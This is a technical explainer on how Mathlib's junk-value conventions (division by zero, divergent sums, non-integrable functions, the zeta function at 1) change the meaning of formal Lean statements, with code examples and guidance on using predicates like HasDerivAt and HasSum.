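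This difference in convention makes a familiar theorem false in Lean. In those textbooks, a convergent product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, but in Lean the product of infinitely many halves converges to 0. The convention also affects the rule that the product of f · g is the product of f times the product of g. If every factor of f is 2 and every factor of g is 1/2, then every factor of f · g is 1, so its product is 1. But the product of f is the junk value 1 and the product of g is 0, which is not junk, so multiplying them gives 0.

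The judge's prompt in *Seed-Prover 1.5* contains the rule that an infinite product is 1 when it doesn't converge. This is correct under Mathlib's meaning of "converge", but a model that applied the textbook meaning would get 1 instead of 0 for the product of infinitely many halves. For the textbook convention, Mathlib's documentation suggests taking the product in `ℝˣ`, the type of nonzero real numbers under multiplication. The product of halves doesn't converge there, because 0 is not in the type.

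### Series in formalized problem collections

*Maestro* (Li, Shui et al., 2026) describes an AI prover that can also disprove statements. One statement it refuted is that an irreducible polynomial with integer coefficients has, on average, one root modulo a prime. The formal version takes the sum over primes p of the number of roots modulo p times p^(−s), divides it by the sum over primes of p^(−s), and claims that the quotient tends to 1 as s approaches 1 from above. This is false because the statement allows the constant polynomial 2, which is irreducible but has no roots. The error does not involve junk values, since both sums converge for s > 1. At s = 1 the sum in the denominator diverges, so the quotient is 0 in Lean, but the limit does not depend on the value there.

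Many of Paul Erdős's problems are about whether the sum of a series is irrational. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection with 3,424 Lean statements drawn from his problems. Problem 267 is whether an infinite series of reciprocals of Fibonacci numbers must have an irrational sum if each index is at least c times the one before, for some fixed c > 1. According to *The Gleason–Kahane–Zelazko theorem* (2026), the collection records the problem as solved and links to a formal proof. Omitting the `Summable` hypothesis would be harmless here, because the indices and the Fibonacci numbers both grow exponentially, so the series always converges.

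For Problem 1051, *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a Lean proof that the sum of 1/(aₙ · aₙ₊₁) is irrational if the integers aₙ grow fast enough. The same development also proves that for every C > 1 there is a sequence of integers for which a certain weighted sum is rational. The junk value cannot make the irrationality theorem true, but it could make the existence theorem true unless the theorem's other conditions force the series to converge or its conclusion includes `Summable`.

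Problem 164, also among the targets of *LeanMarathon*, concerns primitive sets, which are sets of integers greater than 1 in which no element divides another, such as the set of primes. The conjecture is that the sum of 1/(a log a) over a primitive set is never more than its value for the primes, about 1.6366. A formal statement with real-valued sums and no summability condition is equivalent to the conjecture, even though the bound would hold automatically for any primitive set whose series diverged. Every finite subset of a primitive set is primitive, and a finite sum is never junk, so applying the bound to all the finite subsets shows that no partial sum exceeds 1.6366. Since the terms are positive, the series converges.

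Erdős also conjectured that if the reciprocals of a set A of positive integers have an infinite sum, then A contains arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. An equation about a real-valued `∑'` cannot express "infinite sum" directly. The hypothesis should be either `¬ Summable (fun a : A => 1 / (a : ℝ))` or that the sum, taken in `ENNReal`, equals ∞.

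## When several junk values meet in one statement

An equation in Lean can have a junk value on each side. If the two values agree, the equation holds even at points where the textbook formula doesn't apply, so Mathlib can state it without a hypothesis that excludes those points. Otherwise, the equation is false there.

### Derivative formulas that hold everywhere

In Mathlib, the derivative of log x is 1/x for every real x, including 0 (`Real.deriv_log`). As x approaches 0, log x falls without bound, so log is not differentiable at 0 and `deriv` returns 0 there. Mathlib also defines 1/0 as 0, so the two values agree.

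In *Proving cancellation of deriv at non-differentiable points*, Lahfa (2021) tried to prove that the derivative of log(1 + x) is 0 at x = −1 and 1/(1 + x) everywhere else. The hard part was showing that the function is not differentiable at −1. The separate case for x = −1 is unnecessary, because 1/(1 + x) is already 0 there in Lean.

Mathlib states that the derivative of arcsin x is 1/√(1 − x²) for every real x. Its arcsin is constant near x = 2, so the derivative there is 0. The formula also gives 0, because Mathlib defines both √(−3) and 1/0 as 0.

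The junk values in a formula don't always agree. The derivative of x log x is log x + 1 for x ≠ 0. At 0, the slope from 0 to x is log x, which has no finite limit as x tends to 0, so `deriv` returns 0. But Mathlib sets log 0 to 0, so log 0 + 1 is 1. The formula therefore fails at 0, and Mathlib's lemma `Real.deriv_mul_log` assumes x ≠ 0.

The usual formula for the derivative of log f(x) is f′(x)/f(x), and Mathlib's `deriv.log` assumes that f is differentiable at x and that f(x) ≠ 0. Only differentiability is needed. If f is differentiable at x and f(x) = 0, the right side is 0. The left side is also 0, because either f is 0 throughout some interval around x, so log f is constant there, or log f takes arbitrarily large negative values near x and has no derivative at x. Without differentiability the formula can fail. Let f be eˣ for x < 0 and −eˣ for x ≥ 0. Then log f(x) = x in Lean, which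 has derivative 1, but f jumps at 0, so the right side at 0 is 0/(−1) = 0.

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory

example : deriv Real.log 0 = 0 := by
  rw [Real.deriv_log, inv_zero]

example (x : ℝ) : deriv Real.arcsin x = 1 / Real.sqrt (1 - x ^ 2) :=
  congrFun Real.deriv_arcsin x
```

### Integrals of constants

On paper, the integral of a constant c over a set s is the size of s times c. The Lean community's *Integration and Measure Theory*, a tutorial chapter, uses this formula to show how Mathlib's conventions interact. A measure in Mathlib takes values in [0, ∞], so the size of s has to become a real number before we can multiply it by c, and the conversion sends ∞ to 0. If s has infinite size and c ≠ 0, the constant is not integrable on s, so its integral is 0 as well. The formula therefore holds for every set s and every c:

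```lean
example {α : Type*} [MeasurableSpace α] (μ : Measure α) (s : Set α)
    (c : ℝ) : ∫ _ in s, c ∂μ = (μ s).toReal * c := setIntegral_const c
```

The integral of 5 over (0, ∞) is thus 0 · 5 = 0. "The integral of 1 over s is 0" is also a poor way to express that s has measure 0, because it is true of the whole real line. The equation `μ s = 0`, in `ENNReal`, has the intended meaning.

### Changing variables in an integral

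The change-of-variables formula relates an integral over the image f(s) to an integral over s:

∫ over f(s) of g(x) dx = ∫ over s of |det f′(x)| · g(f(x)) dx.

In one dimension, det f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Mathlib assumes that s is measurable and that f is injective on s and has derivative f′ within s, but it assumes nothing about g.

This was the theorem Boldt could not translate into ordinary mathematics. He worried that one integral might be 0 because it doesn't exist while the other exists and equals 0. Sebastien Gouezel replied that a well-designed library should have a companion theorem stating that g is integrable on f(s) exactly when |det f′| · g(f) is integrable on s. Mathlib has this theorem immediately before the formula, under the name `integrableOn_image_iff_integrableOn_abs_det_fderiv_smul`. So either both integrals exist and the formula has its textbook meaning, or neither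 exists and both are 0.

For example, f(t) = eᵗ maps (0, ∞) onto (1, ∞). If g(x) = 1/x², the new integrand is eᵗ · e⁻²ᵗ = e⁻ᵗ, and both integrals are 1. If g(x) = 1/x, the new integrand is the constant 1, and both integrals are 0.

Boldt's worry does come true for a different substitution rule, the one from calculus courses that allows f to turn back on itself:

∫ from a to b of g(f(x)) · f′(x) dx = ∫ from f(a) to f(b) of g(u) du.

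The substitution rule equates the integral of g(f(x))f′(x) from a to b with the integral of g(u) from f(a) to f(b). For f(x) = x² and g(u) = 1/u on [−1, 1], the left integrand is 2/x, which is not integrable, so Mathlib gives the left side the junk value 0. The right side is an integral from 1 to 1, whose true value is 0, so the equation holds only by accident. On [−1, 2] the left side is still 0, but the right side is the integral of 1/u from 1 to 4, or about 1.39. Mathlib's basic version of the rule, `intervalIntegral.integral_comp_mul_deriv`, assumes that g is continuous, which rules out 1/u.

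### Iterated integrals with different values

An integral over a square can be computed one variable at a time, and for well-behaved functions the order makes no difference. The standard counterexample for other functions is

f(x, y) = (x² − y²) / (x² + y²)²

on the unit square, where x and y run from 0 to 1.

1. For fixed x > 0, f(x, y) is the derivative of y/(x² + y²) with respect to y. Its integral over y is therefore 1/(x² + 1).
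2. The integral of 1/(x² + 1) over x is π/4. This is the iterated integral with y first.
3. Swapping x and y changes the sign of f, so the iterated integral with x first is −π/4.
4. For y between 0 and x, f is nonnegative, and its integral over that range is x/(2x²) = 1/(2x). The integral of 1/(2x) from 0 to 1 is infinite, so f is not integrable on the square. Mathlib's double integral is 0.

The iterated integrals, π/4 and −π/4, are also correct on paper, and only the double integral is a junk value. By Fubini's theorem, all three integrals are equal when f is integrable on the product, and the Lean community's chapter states the theorem with that hypothesis.

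Mathematicians often skip this check for nonnegative functions, because Tonelli's theorem allows any order if we accept ∞ as a value. That is correct in Lean for the lower integral `∫⁻`, but not for `∫`. On the same square, let f(x, y) be 1/y for x < 1/2 and 1 for x ≥ 1/2. On paper, every order gives ∞. In Lean:

- With y first, the inner integral is a junk 0 for x < 1/2 and 1 for x ≥ 1/2, so the result is 1/2.
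- With x first, the inner integral is 1/(2y) + 1/2. This is not integrable over y, so the result is 0.
- The double integral is 0.

By the nonzero test, a double integral equal to 1/2 would show that f is integrable on the square, but an iterated integral equal to 1/2 shows only that the outer integral exists.

Mathlib's criterion for integrability on a product, `integrable_prod_iff`, needs two conditions because of the same problem. For a measurable f, the first requires the integral of |f(x, y)| over y to be an integrable function of x. The example satisfies this condition, since the integral is 0 or 1. The second requires f(x, y) to be integrable in y for almost every x, which fails in the example for every x < 1/2.

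### What other exchange theorems assume

Analysts also move limits, sums and derivatives in and out of integrals and sums. The table gives the main guard for each exchange, omitting measurability conditions. Integrals are over x in (1, ∞), where in Mathlib the integral of 1/x is 0 and the integral of 1/x² is 1.

| Exchange | Guard | Lemma | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit and integral | one integrable function bounds the absolute value of every fₙ | `tendsto_integral_of_dominated_convergence` | fₙ = 1/x² + 1/(nx): every integral is 0, but the limit has integral 1 |
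| sum and integral | every fₙ integrable, and the integrals of their absolute values summable | `hasSum_integral_of_summable_integral_norm` | f₀ = 1/x, f₁ = 1/x² − 1/x, the rest 0: the integrals add up to 0, but the sum has integral 1 |
| derivative and sum | every fₙ differentiable, their derivatives bounded by a summable sequence, and the series summable at some point | `deriv_tsum_apply` | fₙ = 1 + x/2ⁿ: the sum has derivative 0, but the derivatives add up to 2 |
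| derivative and integral | F integrable at the given t, and its t-derivative bounded near t by an integrable function | `hasDerivAt_integral_of_dominated_loc_of_deriv_le` | F = 1/x + t/x²: the integral has derivative 0, but the t-derivative has integral 1 |

In the example for limits, fₙ differs from its limit by at most 1/n at every point, so even uniform convergence is not enough.

Exchanging a sum and an integral requires each term to be integrable and the integrals of the absolute values to be summable. The second condition is not enough by itself. Neither 1/x nor 1/x² − 1/x is integrable, so Mathlib gives the integrals of their absolute values the value 0, and a series of zeros is summable. Mathlib's `integral_tsum` instead takes these integrals and their sum in `ENNReal` and assumes that the total is not ∞, which replaces both conditions.

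Sometimes the junk values agree here as well. In Lean, the derivative of the sum 1 + x + x² + ... equals the term-by-term derivative 1 + 2x + 3x² + ... for every real x. For |x| < 1 this is an ordinary theorem. For |x| > 1 the first series has sum 0 at x and at all nearby points, so its derivative is 0, and the second series is not summable, so its sum is also 0. At 1 and −1 the first sum is discontinuous and the second series diverges, so both sides are again 0.

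### The zeta function as a bare series

When the real part of s is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum of a series:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ....

Mathematicians extend ζ(s) to all other complex numbers except 1 by analytic continuation, the only extension that keeps the function differentiable. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every other zero has real part 1/2.

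Someone who formalizes only the series might write ζ(s) as `∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s`. For real part greater than 1 this is correct. For real part at most 1 the series is not summable, so the sum is 0. Every such s would count as a zero of ζ, including s = 0, which is not a trivial zero and doesn't have real part 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis stated this way is false, and the proof of its negation is short:

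```lean
theorem series_eq_zero {s : ℂ} (hs : s.re ≤ 1) :
    ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s = 0 := by
  apply tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable
  intro h
  exact absurd (Complex.summable_one_div_nat_cpow.mp h) (not_lt.mpr hs)

-- false statement: the Riemann hypothesis for the bare series
example : ¬ ∀ s : ℂ, ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  intro h
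  have h1 : ¬ ∃ n : ℕ, (0 : ℂ) = -2 * (n + 1) := by
    rintro ⟨n, hn⟩
    have h2 : (n : ℂ) + 1 = 0 := by
      linear_combination (1 / 2 : ℂ) * hn
    exact Nat.cast_add_one_ne_zero n h2
  have h3 := h 0 (series_eq_zero (by simp)) h1 zero_ne_one
  norm_num at h3
```

Other theorems become trivial instead. Hardy proved in 1914 that ζ has infinitely many zeros with real part 1/2 (MathWorld, *Riemann Hypothesis*). For the bare series, every number with real part 1/2 is a zero. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* states that `riemannZeta s` equals the series when the real part of s exceeds 1, and notes that this is false otherwise.

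An ordered sum does not rescue this series, which still diverges when the real part of s is between 0 and 1. It does help with the alternating series

η(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − ...,

whose partial sums converge whenever the real part is positive. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every zero of η with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. With Mathlib's default sum this claim is false too, since η would be 0 throughout that strip. With the `conditional` filter it has the right meaning.

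Recovering ζ from η by division would be a mistake, though. The two functions satisfy η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) · ζ(s), so ζ(s) = η(s) / (1 − 2^(1−s)) wherever the denominator is nonzero. Where the denominator is 0, Lean would return 0 for the quotient. This happens at s = 1 and also at other points with real part 1, such as s = 1 + 2πi/log 2, where the true ζ is not 0. A Riemann hypothesis stated with this quotient would therefore be false even with the guard s ≠ 1.

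### How division by zero produces ζ(1)

Mathlib uses a different construction, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes in three steps. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial.

1. Construct a function Λ₀ that is differentiable at every complex number.
2. Set Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).
3. Set ζ(s) = Λ(s) / (π^(−s/2) · Γ(s/2)) for s ≠ 0, and ζ(0) = −1/2.

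At s = 1, the second step contains 1/(1 − 1), which is 0 in Lean. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Λ₀(1) is 1 + (γ − log 4π)/2, or about 0.023, where γ is Euler's constant. This is an ordinary value that does not depend on any convention.
- Λ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1 − 0, which is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977.
- The denominator in step 3 is 1, because Γ(1/2) = √π. So ζ(1) is also about −0.977.

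The convention replaces the one infinite term with 0 and leaves the finite remainder. Near s = 1, ζ(s) is approximately 1/(s − 1) + γ, and the denominator in step 3 is approximately 1 − (s − 1)(γ + log 4π)/2. Their product is Λ(s), and removing the term 1/(s − 1) leaves γ − (γ + log 4π)/2 = (γ − log 4π)/2 at s = 1.

Mathlib's value for ζ(1) depends on how it constructs ζ. If Mathlib had built ζ as 1/(s − 1) plus a differentiable function, ζ(1) would have been γ, or about 0.58.

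Junk values also enter step 3 at other values of s. At s = −2 the denominator contains Γ(−1), which is undefined on paper and 0 in Mathlib. Dividing by it gives ζ(−2) = 0, which happens to be correct, as it does at the other trivial zeros. At s = 0 the same calculation would give 0, which is wrong, so the definition sets ζ(0) = −1/2 separately. Otherwise Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis would be false, because 0 would be a nontrivial zero and the condition s ≠ 1 would not exclude it.

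### Why Mathlib proves that ζ(1) is not 0

Mathlib's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis omitted the condition s ≠ 1, as Loeffler and Stoll recount, so it would have been false if the junk value ζ(1) had been 0.

Showing that ζ(1) ≠ 0 takes some analysis, because one first needs the formula for it. The main ingredient is that ζ(s) − 1/(s − 1) tends to γ as s tends to 1. Mathlib's *Asymptotics of ζ s as s → 1 or s → 0* outlines the proof:

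1. Let F(s) be the sum over n = 1, 2, 3, ... of the integral of (x − n)/x^(s+1) from n to n + 1.
2. For real s > 1, F(s) = 1/(s − 1) − ζ(s)/s. Rearranging gives ζ(s) − 1/(s − 1) = 1 − s · F(s).
3. F is continuous on [1, ∞), and F(1) = 1 − γ.
4. So as s decreases to 1, ζ(s) − 1/(s − 1) tends to 1 − (1 − γ) = γ. A further argument extends the limit to complex s.

Once we have the formula (γ − log 4π)/2, the rest is easy. Euler's constant is less than 1, and log 4π is more than 1 because 4π is greater than e, so the value is negative. Mathlib calls the result `riemannZeta_one_ne_zero`. It makes the versions with and without s ≠ 1 equivalent:

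```lean
example : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  constructor
  · intro h s hs ht
    refine h s hs ht ?_
    rintro rfl
    exact riemannZeta_one_ne_zero hs
  · intro h s hs ht _
    exact h s hs ht
```

Other statements about zeros can depend on the same fact. One conjecture is that every zero of ζ is simple, meaning that the derivative there is not 0. Since ζ is not continuous at 1, its `deriv` at 1 is 0. If ζ(1) were also 0, then 1 would be a counterexample to any formal version of the conjecture that did not exclude it.

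The exact wording of `RiemannHypothesis` became more important on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of it, about 17 million lines long, produced with Anthropic's Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that no conventional, human-readable explanation of the argument was yet available, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and at least two years of scrutiny before awarding its million-dollar prize for the problem.

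Junk values do not affect the meaning of this theorem, and we can check that without following Mathlib's construction of ζ. Mathlib proves that `riemannZeta` is differentiable at every s ≠ 1 and equals the series when the real part of s exceeds 1. By the uniqueness of analytic continuation, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so `riemannZeta` is the ordinary zeta function there. The theorem's condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one remaining point, where the value of `riemannZeta` is junk.

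## Predicates that rule out junk values: HasDerivAt, HasSum and Integrable

Mathlib's predicates usually make it unnecessary to work out how a junk value affects a statement. Statements such as `deriv f x = c` and `∑' n, f n = c` are in value form, because they use only the number that the operation returns. The corresponding predicate forms, `HasDerivAt f c x` and `HasSum f c`, mean that the derivative or sum exists and equals c. If it doesn't exist, the predicate is false for every c, including 0.

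### The exact relation between the two forms

For real functions and real series, the predicate form is equivalent to the value form plus a guard:

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory Set Filter

example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (c x : ℝ) :
    HasDerivAt f c x ↔ DifferentiableAt ℝ f x ∧ deriv f x = c := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.differentiableAt, h.deriv⟩
  · rintro ⟨h, rfl⟩
    exact h.hasDerivAt

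example (f : ℕ → ℝ) (c : ℝ) :
    HasSum f c ↔ Summable f ∧ ∑' n, f n = c := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    exact ⟨h.summable, h.tsum_eq⟩
  · rintro ⟨h, rfl⟩
    exact h.hasSum
```

A proof of the predicate form immediately gives the value form, but the converse also needs a proof that the derivative or sum exists.

The value form alone covers two cases. Loogle, a search engine for Lean declarations, lists a lemma called `deriv_mem_iff` that separates them. For any set s, `deriv f x` belongs to s exactly when one of the following holds:

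- f is differentiable at x and its derivative belongs to s.
- f is not differentiable at x and 0 belongs to s.

If s contains only the number c, the lemma describes the equation `deriv f x = c`. For c ≠ 0 the second case is impossible, so `deriv f x = c` is equivalent to `HasDerivAt f c x`. This equivalence is the nonzero test, stated as a theorem. It fails for c = 0. For example, if f is the absolute value function, `deriv f 0 = 0` is true but `HasDerivAt f 0 0` is false. Other choices of s cover inequalities.

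For the Bochner integral, the equivalent of the predicate form is a pair of statements, `Integrable f μ` and `∫ x, f x ∂μ = c`. For an integral over a set s, the integrability condition is `IntegrableOn f s μ`. The pair has the intended meaning when f takes values in a complete space, such as ℝ or ℂ.

Mathlib has a predicate called `HasIntegral`, but it belongs to a separate theory of integrals over bounded boxes. Mathlib's *McShane integrability vs Bochner integrability* proves that every Bochner integrable function has the same integral in the box theory, under both the McShane and Henstock definitions. The converse fails for the Henstock integral. For example, the derivative of x² sin(1/x²) is not Bochner integrable on [0, 1], but its Henstock integral is sin 1, consistent with the fundamental theorem of calculus. Since the boxes are bounded, this theory doesn't directly handle integrals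 over (0, ∞).

The predicate form also makes proofs shorter. The rule `deriv_add` requires separate proofs that f and g are differentiable. `HasDerivAt.add` takes proofs of `HasDerivAt f a x` and `HasDerivAt g b x` and returns a proof of `HasDerivAt (f + g) (a + b) x`, so each step establishes differentiability along with the value of the derivative.

A predicate is a proposition, so it can't be used as a number in a formula. The usual workaround is to name the derivative. To state the equation f′(x)² = 4f(x), we can introduce a function `f'` and require both `HasDerivAt f (f' x) x` and `f' x ^ 2 = 4 * f x` for every x. If we instead write `deriv f x` for `f' x` and include no differentiability hypothesis, the equation has false solutions, such as the function that is x² for x < 1 and 0 for x ≥ 1.

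### When the value is unique

The step from `HasSum f c` to `∑' n, f n = c` relies on the series having only one sum. In Mathlib, the lemmas `HasSum.unique` and `HasSum.tsum_eq` therefore assume that the values lie in a separated space, which Lean calls `T2Space`. In such a space, any two different points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. ℝ, ℂ, the extended reals and all normed spaces are separated, and Lean finds the proof automatically. (For a sum along an arbitrary filter, the lemmas also need the guard `L.NeBot`.)

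For a space that is not separated, take pairs of real numbers and let the length of (a, b) be |a|. The pairs (2, 0) and (2, 5) are then at distance 0, so every neighborhood of one contains the other. Consider the series

(1, 0) + (1/2, 0) + (1/4, 0) + ....

`HasSum` holds for this series with sum (2, b) for every real b, because the second coordinate doesn't affect the distance. `∑'` returns an arbitrary one of these pairs, so we can't prove that it is (2, 0). The other direction doesn't need separation, so if `f` is summable and `∑' n, f n = c`, then `HasSum f c` holds.

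This problem arises in spaces of functions. If the distance between f and g is the integral of |f − g|, two functions that differ only at a single point are at distance 0. The space L¹ avoids this because its definition identifies functions that are equal almost everywhere.

Derivatives can also fail to be unique. Mathlib proves that the derivative at a point is unique for functions between normed spaces, with no separate hypothesis on the space. Recent versions define derivatives in more general spaces, where some lemmas need such a hypothesis. For example, `fderiv_id`, which states that the derivative of the identity map is the identity map, assumes `T2Space`, according to Loogle. In the space of pairs above, the map (h, k) ↦ (h, 0) is also a derivative of the identity, because the error (0, k) has length 0.

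A derivative within a set may not be unique, even in a separated space, because every number is a derivative at an isolated point of the set. The uniqueness theorem in *Analysis.Section_10_1*, from the Lean companion to Tao's textbook, therefore assumes that the set contains other points arbitrarily close to the point where the derivative is taken.

### Hypothesis or conclusion

Once we know which guard a statement needs, we have to decide whether to make it a hypothesis, as in `Summable f → ∑' n, f n = c`, or part of the conclusion, as in `Summable f ∧ ∑' n, f n = c`. If f is summable, both statements have the same truth value as the equation alone. If f is not summable, the first is true for every c and the second is false for every c.

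When a theorem is about an arbitrary function, the predicate that rules out junk values normally belongs in the hypotheses, where it restricts the theorem to the intended functions. `Integrable (X 0)` does this in the strong law of large numbers.

When a theorem is about one specific function, or claims that a function with certain properties exists, the guard normally belongs in the conclusion. A hypothesis such as "1/(n(n + 1)) is summable" has no variable to restrict, so it is either true or false. If true, it lets the prover assume a fact they should have proved, and if false, it makes the theorem vacuous.

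The amount given away can be large. The Flint Hills series has terms f(n) = 1/(n³ sin² n) for n ≥ 1. The number 355 is very close to 113π, so sin 355 is about −0.00003, and the term at n = 355 is about 24.6. Since no term is negative, the implication

`Summable f → 24 < ∑' n, f n`

follows from that single term. With `Summable f` in the conclusion, a proof must also show that the series converges. That is a hard problem, because it depends on how closely fractions can approximate π. Omitting the guard doesn't make the problem easier, since a sum greater than 24 can't be the junk value. An author who wanted only the easy lower bound should use the hypothesis, and one who wanted to ask about convergence must not.

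The same choice exists in predicate form, where it appears as a choice of quantifier. "The sum of the series is irrational" has two natural translations:

- For every s, if `HasSum f s`, then s is irrational.
- There is an s such that `HasSum f s` and s is irrational.

They agree for every summable series. For a series that is not summable, the version with "for every" is vacuous and the version with "there is" is false:

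```lean
-- vacuous: the harmonic series has no sum
example : ∀ s : ℝ, HasSum (fun n : ℕ => 1 / (n : ℝ)) s → Irrational s :=
  fun _ h => absurd h.summable Real.not_summable_one_div_natCast
```

The same proof would show that every sum of the harmonic series is rational. So a statement can be vacuous even if it uses a predicate.

Negation needs similar care. On paper, "the sum is not 5" normally means that the series converges to some other number. `¬ HasSum f 5` is also true when the series has no sum, and so is `∑' n, f n ≠ 5`, because the junk value is 0. `Summable f ∧ ∑' n, f n ≠ 5` expresses the usual meaning.

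One example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses together shows that the theorem is not vacuous. Proving in Lean, as a separate lemma, that the example satisfies them is better than checking on paper, because the proof then uses Lean's own conventions.

### One integral in four versions

The textbook value of the integral of sin x / x over (0, ∞) is π/2, but the function is not integrable in Mathlib's sense.

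The code below assumes that integrability fails (hypothesis h) and proves what follows from this for three versions of the claim. The fourth version is the correct statement, given without a proof.

```lean
noncomputable def sinDiv (x : ℝ) : ℝ := Real.sin x / x

-- the bare equation is false
example (h : ¬ IntegrableOn sinDiv (Ioi 0)) :
    ¬ (∫ x in Ioi (0 : ℝ), sinDiv x) = Real.pi / 2 := by
  have h0 : (∫ x in Ioi (0 : ℝ), sinDiv x) = 0 := integral_undef h
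  rw [h0]
  exact (half_pos Real.pi_pos).ne

-- integrability as a hypothesis: vacuous, so any c will do
example (h : ¬ IntegrableOn sinDiv (Ioi 0)) (c : ℝ) :
    IntegrableOn sinDiv (Ioi 0) →
      (∫ x in Ioi (0 : ℝ), sinDiv x) = c :=
  fun h' => absurd h' h

-- integrability in the conclusion: false
example (h : ¬ IntegrableOn sinDiv (Ioi 0)) :
    ¬ (IntegrableOn sinDiv (Ioi 0) ∧
      (∫ x in Ioi (0 : ℝ), sinDiv x) = Real.pi / 2) :=
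  fun h' => h h'.1

-- a limit of integrals over [0, R]: correct
def DirichletIntegral : Prop :=
  Tendsto (fun R : ℝ => ∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..R, sinDiv x)
    atTop (nhds (Real.pi / 2))
```

Guarding the bare equation with an integrability hypothesis makes the statement worse. It becomes provable, but only because the hypothesis is false, so the same proof works with 17 in place of π/2.

Putting integrability in the conclusion makes the formal statement false, because sin x / x doesn't satisfy `IntegrableOn`. It looks like a faithful translation of the textbook theorem because a proof such as ProofWiki's *Dirichlet Integral/Proof 2* first shows that the integral converges and then works towards the value π/2. But that proof is about the improper integral, and `IntegrableOn` is a stricter condition than convergence of the improper integral.

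The limit version has the textbook meaning. For every R, the function is integrable on [0, R] because it never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so none of the integrals in the limit is a junk value. The function's value at 0 doesn't matter, because changing a function at one point doesn't change its integral. Lean computes sin 0 / 0 as 0, while Isabelle's *Theory Sinc_Integral* defines the function to be 1 there, which makes it continuous.

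For other functions, the four versions give different results. The table compares sin x / x with e⁻ˣ, whose integral over (0, ∞) is 1, and with 1/x over (1, ∞), where the claimed value is the junk value 0.

| Version | e⁻ˣ, value 1 | sin x / x, value π/2 | 1/x, value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare equation | true | false | trivial |
| integrability as a hypothesis | true, but convergence is given away | vacuous | vacuous |
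| integrability in the conclusion | true | false | false |
| limit of integrals up to R | true | true | false, since log R grows without bound |

For an integrable function such as e⁻ˣ, the best choice is integrability in the conclusion, because it states the most.

The limit version can also hide a junk value if the integrals inside it don't exist. The integral of 1/x from 0 to R diverges for every R > 0, so Lean gives it the value 0. These zeros tend to 0, and Lean accepts a proof that the limit exists:

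```lean
example : Tendsto (fun R : ℝ => ∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..R, x⁻¹)
    atTop (nhds 0) := by
  have h : (fun R : ℝ => ∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..R, x⁻¹) = fun _ => 0 := by
    funext R
    rcases eq_or_ne R 0 with rfl | hR
    · exact intervalIntegral.integral_same
    · apply intervalIntegral.integral_undef
      intro hi
      rcases intervalIntegrable_inv_iff.mp hi with h0 | h0
      · exact hR h0.symm
      · exact h0 left_mem_uIcc
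  rw [h]
  exact tendsto_const_nhds
```

`Tendsto` rules out a missing limit, but the integral inside the limit can still take a junk value, so each operation in a nested expression needs its own predicate.

### Safe versions of common phrases

In this table, f is real-valued and μ is a probability measure. The code assumes the `open` line from the first example.

| Informal phrase | Safe formal version |
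|---|---|
| f′(a) = c | `HasDerivAt f c a` |
| f has slope c at a from the right | `HasDerivWithinAt f c (Ici a) a` |
| the series converges to c | `HasSum f c (SummationFilter.conditional ℕ)` |
| the series converges absolutely, with sum c | `HasSum f c` |
| f has finite mean m | `Integrable f μ ∧ ∫ x, f x ∂μ = m` |
| the nonnegative random variable f has infinite mean | `∫⁻ x, ENNReal.ofReal (f x) ∂μ = ⊤` |
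| the improper integral of f from 0 to ∞ is c | `(∀ R > 0, IntervalIntegrable f volume 0 R) ∧ Tendsto (fun R => ∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..R, f x) atTop (nhds c)` |
| the supremum of s is c | `IsLUB s c` |
| f(x) tends to c as x tends to a | `Tendsto f (nhdsWithin a {a}ᶜ) (nhds c)` |

The default `HasSum f c` requires absolute convergence, so a theorem that concludes it is stronger than one that concludes ordinary convergence, and is false for the alternating harmonic series. A theorem that assumes it is weaker. For example, "if a series converges, its terms tend to 0" would cover only absolutely convergent series. The `conditional` filter expresses ordinary convergence in both conclusions and hypotheses.

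Mathlib's `limUnder` function returns the value of a limit. If the limit doesn't exist, it returns an unspecified element instead of 0, so even a nonzero value, as in `limUnder atTop g = 3`, doesn't show that `g` has a limit. The predicate `Tendsto g atTop (nhds 3)` states that `g` converges to 3.

### Computing the guard along with the derivative

Finding all the guards by hand is tedious for a long formula. Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, describes a program that finds them for derivatives. Given a function f, the command `differentiate f` returns three things:

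- a formula f′ for the derivative
- a condition on x, called the domain
- a proof that `HasDerivAt f (f' x) x` holds for every x in the domain

The program searches Mathlib for theorems whose conclusion is a `HasDerivAt` statement and applies them from the outside of the formula inwards. Shahin's main example is log(3/x):

1. The outermost operation is log. Its rule needs the derivative of 3/x and the condition 3/x ≠ 0. The program adds the condition to the domain and goes on to 3/x.
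2. The quotient rule needs the derivatives of 3 and x and the condition x ≠ 0, which the program also adds to the domain.
3. The derivatives of 3 and x are 0 and 1, with no further conditions.
4. The program combines the results into (0 · x − 3 · 1) / x² / (3/x), with the domain "x ≠ 0 and 3/x ≠ 0".
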